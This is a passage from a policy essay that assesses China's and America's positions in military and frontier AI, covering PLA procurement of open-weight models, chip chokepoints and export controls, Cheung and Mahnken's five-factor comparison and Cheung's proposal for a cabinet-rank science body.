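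Open-weight models further reduce the need for central direction. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. Airbnb, for example, told the House investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. The PLA can likewise put DeepSeek's models on a closed network without asking the company, so a military tender that names DeepSeek is not evidence that the company works for the military.

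The House committees did find signs of a closer relationship in one case. According to IANS, people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not report what the visitors discussed. Even if the committees are right, the visits would show direct contact between a military unit and a company, with no sign that a party commission arranged it.

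Military AI, too, still depends on absorbing foreign technology. Baptista's (2026) Reuters report, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, found that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence purposes. The House committees, citing federal investigations, accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. Probasco and colleagues consider China a leader in facial recognition and competitive in language models, so its AI is not merely derivative. But the reliance on American models is hard to reconcile with the clean shift to original innovation that Cheung saw at the parade. Learning from a rival's model is inexpensive, and the result may be good enough for many military tasks.

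### Chokepoint technologies

Chips are a harder problem for China because they can't be downloaded. They are a typical chokepoint technology, one that China needs and foreign suppliers control. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper close to the science ministry, identified 35 such technologies and products, including semiconductors and photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Cheung cites a 2023 review by Chinese media organisations that found only 14 chokepoints left.

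That would be rapid progress, but the figure is a poor measure of progress in chips. It gives every item equal weight, so a new source of high-strength stainless steel would count for as much as a new photolithography machine. Cheung doesn't say which 14 remained. He also doesn't say what the reviewers accepted as a breakthrough, which matters because a working prototype comes years before a factory that can supply the whole country.

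The Chinese Academy of Engineering's 2019 and 2023 assessments are more useful, because they list integrated circuits among the five sectors with the widest gaps. Cheung's translation understates these gaps. He says ten sectors have a "large" gap and the worst five a "significant" one, but the Chinese phrase for the five, 差距巨大, means "the gap is huge".

His footnotes for the two assessments also appear to be swapped. He cites a March 2021 article for the 2023 update and a November 2023 article for the 2019 study.

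In *Evaluation of Breakthrough Development Effectiveness in Ten Key Areas of China's Manufacturing Industry*, published in the Academy's journal, Wang Liheng, You Zheng and colleagues (2026) judged 16 industries by their market influence, technology and security of supply. They rated five as world-leading and two as advanced. Eight had largely met their targets but still trailed the best, and one had missed its target and was far behind. In the same issue, Wu Hequan, Yu Xiaohui and colleagues (2026) reported in *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry* that advanced chip manufacturing still lagged and that China could not supply enough of its own core components. They list high-end chips, core software and key equipment as chokepoints to overcome in the next decade.

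Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA had requested advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. This also suggests that the PLA can't get equally good chips in China, since it would otherwise have little reason to ask for ones that Washington might cut off.

### What export controls have done

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Some restricted chips evidently still reach China. Pearson (2026) reported in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* that the House Select Committee on China accused China in April 2026 of using "sophisticated smuggling networks" to obtain them.

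The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners with government procurement records. It found that the partners had won contracts from five of the seven universities most closely tied to the defence industry, from subsidiaries of three large arms makers and from a PLA unit. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips or equivalents, but the records did not show that every deal included them. Contracts with military-linked or blacklisted buyers averaged about $250,000, which might pay for servers to run a model but not for the computing power to train a leading one.

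That difference matters because the PLA doesn't have to train its own models. A civilian company can train one on American chips, and the PLA can then run it on much less powerful hardware. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, summarized in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's chairman argues that this happened with DeepSeek, which received technical support from Nvidia and whose models the PLA later procured. Nvidia said it worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI ecosystem and improve its own products. If the chairman is right, American chips can help the PLA even when only civilian companies use them, and controls aimed only at military buyers will leave much of that benefit in place.

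The CSET researchers conclude that relaxing the controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop and use AI. They are probably right, but their evidence doesn't show how much easier it would be. Many of the tasks on the wish list, such as translating documents or cleaning up sonar signals, may not need the best chips.

The export controls are probably slowing China's access to computing power for now, while giving it more reason to replace foreign suppliers later. In response, China's science minister promised in October 2025 to put more resources into research under the 2026–2030 plan and named semiconductors among the technologies to develop. The controls also help Chinese chipmakers by sending them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

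But China wanted self-reliance before the controls existed. Its 2015 industrial strategy, "Made in China 2025", already aimed at secure domestic manufacturing, three years before the ZTE sanctions and seven before the chip restrictions. American pressure has made that policy more urgent, but it is difficult to say how much of China's later progress would have happened anyway. Even with the added urgency, China has not yet closed the gap in advanced chipmaking.

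PLA tenders could provide a better test. CSET plans to publish an analysis of how often they specify American chips. A decline over several years would suggest that Chinese substitutes had become good enough, though it could also mean that the PLA had stopped naming American chips in public.

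## Is China or the United States better placed, and what follows for AI?

In 2023 Cheung judged the United States better placed, with reservations. He and Thomas Mahnken compared the two countries' techno-security systems in *The Decisive Decade* (Cheung and Mahnken, 2023), written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute that Mahnken runs. They describe the Chinese system as state-led because the Communist Party directs it from the top, mainly through state-owned enterprises. In the American system, which they call "anti-statist", the government leaves most innovation to private companies and steps in when it sees an urgent need.

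The second label needs some care, since the American government has played a large role. In 1960 the Pentagon accounted for 36% of the world's research and development spending. But the money was spread across many organisations. The armed services ran their own research organisations, which competed with one another and resisted attempts to coordinate them from above. Companies also did much of the work. Lockheed, for example, developed the U-2 spy plane with the Air Force and the CIA.

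### The five factors

Cheung and Mahnken put China ahead on the first factor, the perception of threat. China began to treat the United States as a serious technological threat in the late 1990s and quietly mobilised against it. The United States was preoccupied with terrorism and thought Chinese forces too far behind to matter, so it didn't mobilise until the late 2010s. That head start let China close much of the gap with the United States. China's lead on this factor was shrinking by 2023 because the United States had made China its main adversary, though it still had to deal with Russia and the Middle East.

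They rate China and the United States as even on leadership and coordination. In their view, China's central direction suits rapid catch-up and risky, early-stage work on disruptive technology, while America's separate agencies are better at routine development. Which country benefits depends on whether technology changes gradually or in leaps, which they don't claim to know.

Their examples support only half of this claim. They credit central direction with China's nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, crewed spaceflight and supercomputers, all of which other countries had built first. These are good evidence that the Chinese approach works for catching up, but not that it works for developing technology nobody has built. Meanwhile, the supposedly routine American system produced the semiconductor start-up whose founders laid the basis for Silicon Valley.

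They consider the American model of governance, meaning the rules and incentives that guide companies and laboratories, "far superior". Chinese agencies rely on orders and penalties, while American firms cooperate because they can make money. Xi's government has also cracked down hard on the military and technology companies. They also discuss corruption more than Cheung does in his other work. Several senior executives of China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation went to prison, including its general manager, who was sentenced to twelve years in 2019.

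But according to the same report, the Pentagon's purchasing system is rigid, gives companies few reasons to take risks and discourages them from fixing problems quickly. This weakens the case for incentives. The verdict seems to rest on a comparison of how China's system works in practice with how America's is supposed to work.

The evidence on speed is more favourable to the United States than the authors suggest. They liken the United States to the tortoise and quote a former Pentagon research chief who said the department takes 16 years to turn an idea into a working capability. Some people claim China can do it in under seven years. Yet Cheung's own study of four Chinese programmes, including the J-20 stealth fighter, found that they took 11 to 18 years. Christian Curriden of RAND gave a similar range, 10 to 15 years, at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing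 on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023). Curriden added that Chinese developers start on the next version almost as soon as they finish the first, so China may improve its weapons quickly even if it is slow to introduce them.

The fourth factor covers relations between government and private companies, and between civilian and military industry. Cheung and Mahnken judge that the United States has a significant advantage here because it has decades of experience, while China is at an early stage and keeps private firms in a supporting role. They also say the American arrangement is ageing. By the late 2010s, the five largest US technology companies were spending ten times as much on research as the five largest defence contractors, and the technology companies may decide that military work isn't worth the trouble. The Pentagon's attempts to win over start-ups have been small. In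 2021 it launched a fund for early-stage hardware with $15 million a year, when a comparable British fund had $137 million.

The last factor is the balance between self-reliance and foreign partnership, where China lags "by a large margin". The United States can meet its own needs and also supplies its allies. China wants to be self-reliant but still depends on foreign technology, so a complete break would hurt China more than the United States. China does have experience of losing foreign support, since the Soviet Union cut off its help in the 1960s and Western governments imposed sanctions after the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989. The American weakness is that its arms-export rules also obstruct allies. Boeing developed a combat drone in Australia and Anduril developed an uncrewed submarine there, partly because the rules would then apply to less of the work.

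### Can a count of factors settle the matter?

The United States leads on three factors, China leads on threat perception, and one factor is even. Cheung and Mahnken don't weight the factors, though they call the three American leads "especially critical". If all the leads were the same size, threat perception would have to matter more than those three factors combined for China to come out ahead, so the verdict for the United States would be fairly secure.

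But the leads differ in size, and the factors overlap. Governance and public-private ties both describe how the state treats companies, so the United States gets two points for what may be largely one advantage. Threat perception also affects the other factors, because a government that feels threatened spends more and tries harder to coordinate its agencies. Counting it as one factor in five probably understates its importance.

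The factors also leave out industrial capacity, for which the report has separate figures. Eight American and seven Chinese companies were among the world's 20 largest defence firms in 2021. The American companies had $236 billion in defence revenue, about twice the Chinese companies' $117 billion. With civilian sales included, the Chinese companies took in $441 billion and the American ones $309 billion. The Chinese companies' much larger civilian businesses could be valuable in a long war if their factories can switch to weapons.

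The count can support the conclusion that America had better institutions for this competition in 2023, but not that America will win. Cheung and Mahnken don't claim that it will. They think the outcome depends on how well each system adapts.

### The 2025 reassessment

In his 2025 report, Cheung still thought China had a long way to go, but he saw it catching up in a few fields and was much more worried about American policy. He wrote that the second Trump administration had begun to cut research funding and disrupt the work of leading universities. If this continued, China might draw level and move ahead "sooner rather than later".

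The figure Cheung gives for the cuts only partly supports his warning. He cites an analysis by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which found that the administration's proposed federal science funding for fiscal 2026 was 22% below the previous year's. Congress decides what agencies receive, and Cheung doesn't report what it enacted, so the 22% figure doesn't show how much funding was lost.

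Even a severe cut would leave the United States spending a much larger share of GDP on basic research than China. The proposed cut to basic research is about a third, according to the newspaper article Cheung cites. If all American basic research spending fell by that much, including what companies and universities fund themselves, it would drop from roughly 0.59% of GDP to 0.39%, still more than twice China's 0.16%. The disruption to universities may do more lasting damage, because a laboratory that loses its scientists doesn't get them back as soon as Congress restores its budget.

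### A cabinet-rank science body

Cheung's main proposal is to give American science policy a more powerful leader. Many departments now compete over that policy, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is small and junior. He wants a dedicated organisation whose head has cabinet rank, scientific expertise and enough political influence to coordinate the departments. His model is Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research. He says the United States need not copy China's highly centralised system.

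This also revises the 2023 comparison, in which Cheung and Mahnken rated the two countries even on leadership, partly because American agencies "coordinate closely together". Two years later Cheung found "endemic bureaucratic fragmentation" in the United States. If the later description is right, the United States may already have been behind on leadership in 2023.

*The Decisive Decade* itself contains the best argument against centralising. American scientific leaders of the early Cold War believed that top-down systems were too rigid for pioneering research, and Cheung and Mahnken think the decentralised approach gave the United States an advantage over the Soviet Union. When several agencies fund research, one can support a good idea that another rejects. A single powerful office could prevent this, especially if it controlled budgets.

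Supporters of Cheung's proposal can point to the American response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957. Officials blamed fragmentation for America's apparent lag and created central agencies under the secretary of defense, including the one now called DARPA, which funds speculative military research. But DARPA's example supports a particular kind of centralisation, because the agency gave researchers another source of money outside the armed services and left the services' own laboratories in place.

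A cabinet post would also do little about the danger Cheung considers most urgent, because a president who wanted to cut science could appoint someone to do it. The proposal makes most sense if the government already wants to support research but can't get its departments to work together.

His earlier recommendations were narrower. At the 2023 hearing he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American defence specialists knew very little about Chinese weapons research, and suggested a dedicated research centre within the Pentagon. With Mahnken, he also called for a new institution to control the spread of dual-use and emerging technologies.

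### Applying the comparison to frontier AI

*The Decisive Decade* mentions AI only in passing, as one of several fields in which China might claim leadership. Applying its five factors to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) goes beyond the paper's claims.

American developers are ahead, but not by much. Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* reported an estimate in mid-2026 that China was "100 days behind" in frontier models and also lagged in computing power, though it was ahead in everyday use of AI applications. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53 on a broad index of model ability, compared with 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Fong's *China's AI boom triggers global tech realignment*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores describe the summer of 2026. Such comparisons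 also miss models that American companies hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Threat perception no longer favours China. President Trump said in July 2026 that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). Washington has acted on this belief. The administration removed its predecessor's AI rules to move faster, including a planned limit on chip exports that it scrapped two days before it was due to take effect (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

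The two governments may have different goals for AI, however. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, and that they are developing everything this requires, from chips to applications. If so, being a few months ahead with the best model matters less to Beijing than to Washington.

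Leadership and coordination are harder to score, because private companies build the leading models in both countries. The contrast between a state-led system and a market-led one therefore fits missile programmes much better than it fits AI. Fortune (2026) describes an American path of huge data centres, expensive researchers and billion-dollar bets on frontier science. No central planner chose those bets. Cheung and Mahnken thought that central direction was good for disruptive technology at an early stage, but American companies took the lead in large language models without it. In China, too, the models that the PLA has asked for by name come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

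Governance has done less harm to Chinese AI than the 2023 verdict would suggest. Chinese developers are only a few months behind the leaders, which would be hard to sustain if penalties and crackdowns were crippling the industry. One explanation is that following is easier than leading. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls China an "aggressive fast follower" that trails by months at a fraction of the cost, and considers a lasting American advantage unlikely. This is absorption-based innovation in Cheung's sense, particularly if Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of American models, as the House committees allege. In that case, the short gap is stronger evidence that China can follow quickly than that it could lead.

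The United States keeps its advantage in public-private ties when judged by what its companies can build, but that advantage is less certain when judged by what its government can use. The Pentagon once paid for much of the research it needed, but now it often has to adapt technology that companies developed for other customers. *The Decisive Decade* warned that this reliance could turn the American defence establishment into a follower, and frontier AI is an extreme case of it. The PLA has a similar problem, though open-weight models make it easier to solve.

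America's main asset in foreign partnerships is still the chip supply chain. The risks that smugglers take show that China depends on it. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) reports allegations that a California man used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. But *US AI Dominance Vulnerable To China Amid Long-Term 'Structural Challenges', Scholar Says* (HKU School of Governance and Policy, 2026) summarises the political scientist Cheng Li's view that China's energy capacity and large-scale use of AI could gradually narrow the American lead.

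The United States is probably still ahead on the last two factors, and the first is now about even. It has better institutions, better chips and far more money to spend on models, yet its lead over its competitors is surprisingly small, only a matter of months.

### A proposal for Chinese export controls

Some Chinese scientists want China to restrict technology exports too. In June 2026, The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reported that they had identified sensitive or globally competitive technologies in 63 sectors that China might withhold from foreigners. The list was a proposal by researchers, not a government measure.

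Applying such controls strictly to AI model exports would undermine Xi's open AI strategy, which *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) discusses as part of the technological competition with the United States. The scientists' list also complicates the 2023 picture of China as mainly needing other countries' technology, although a government can restrict exports in one field while depending on imports in another.

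### AI safety and cooperation

Searches turned up no statement by Cheung on AI safety or on cooperation between the United States and China over AI. His 2025 report says that the threat of war and arms races has grown since the late 2010s, but that passage is about military rivalry in general.

Other writers see some common ground between the governments. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, finds that both increasingly regard AI safety as a strategic issue, while trusting each other less. China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington see as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that talk of a race is dangerous because the technology carries extreme risks, and that the two countries could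 be allies against an AI catastrophe.
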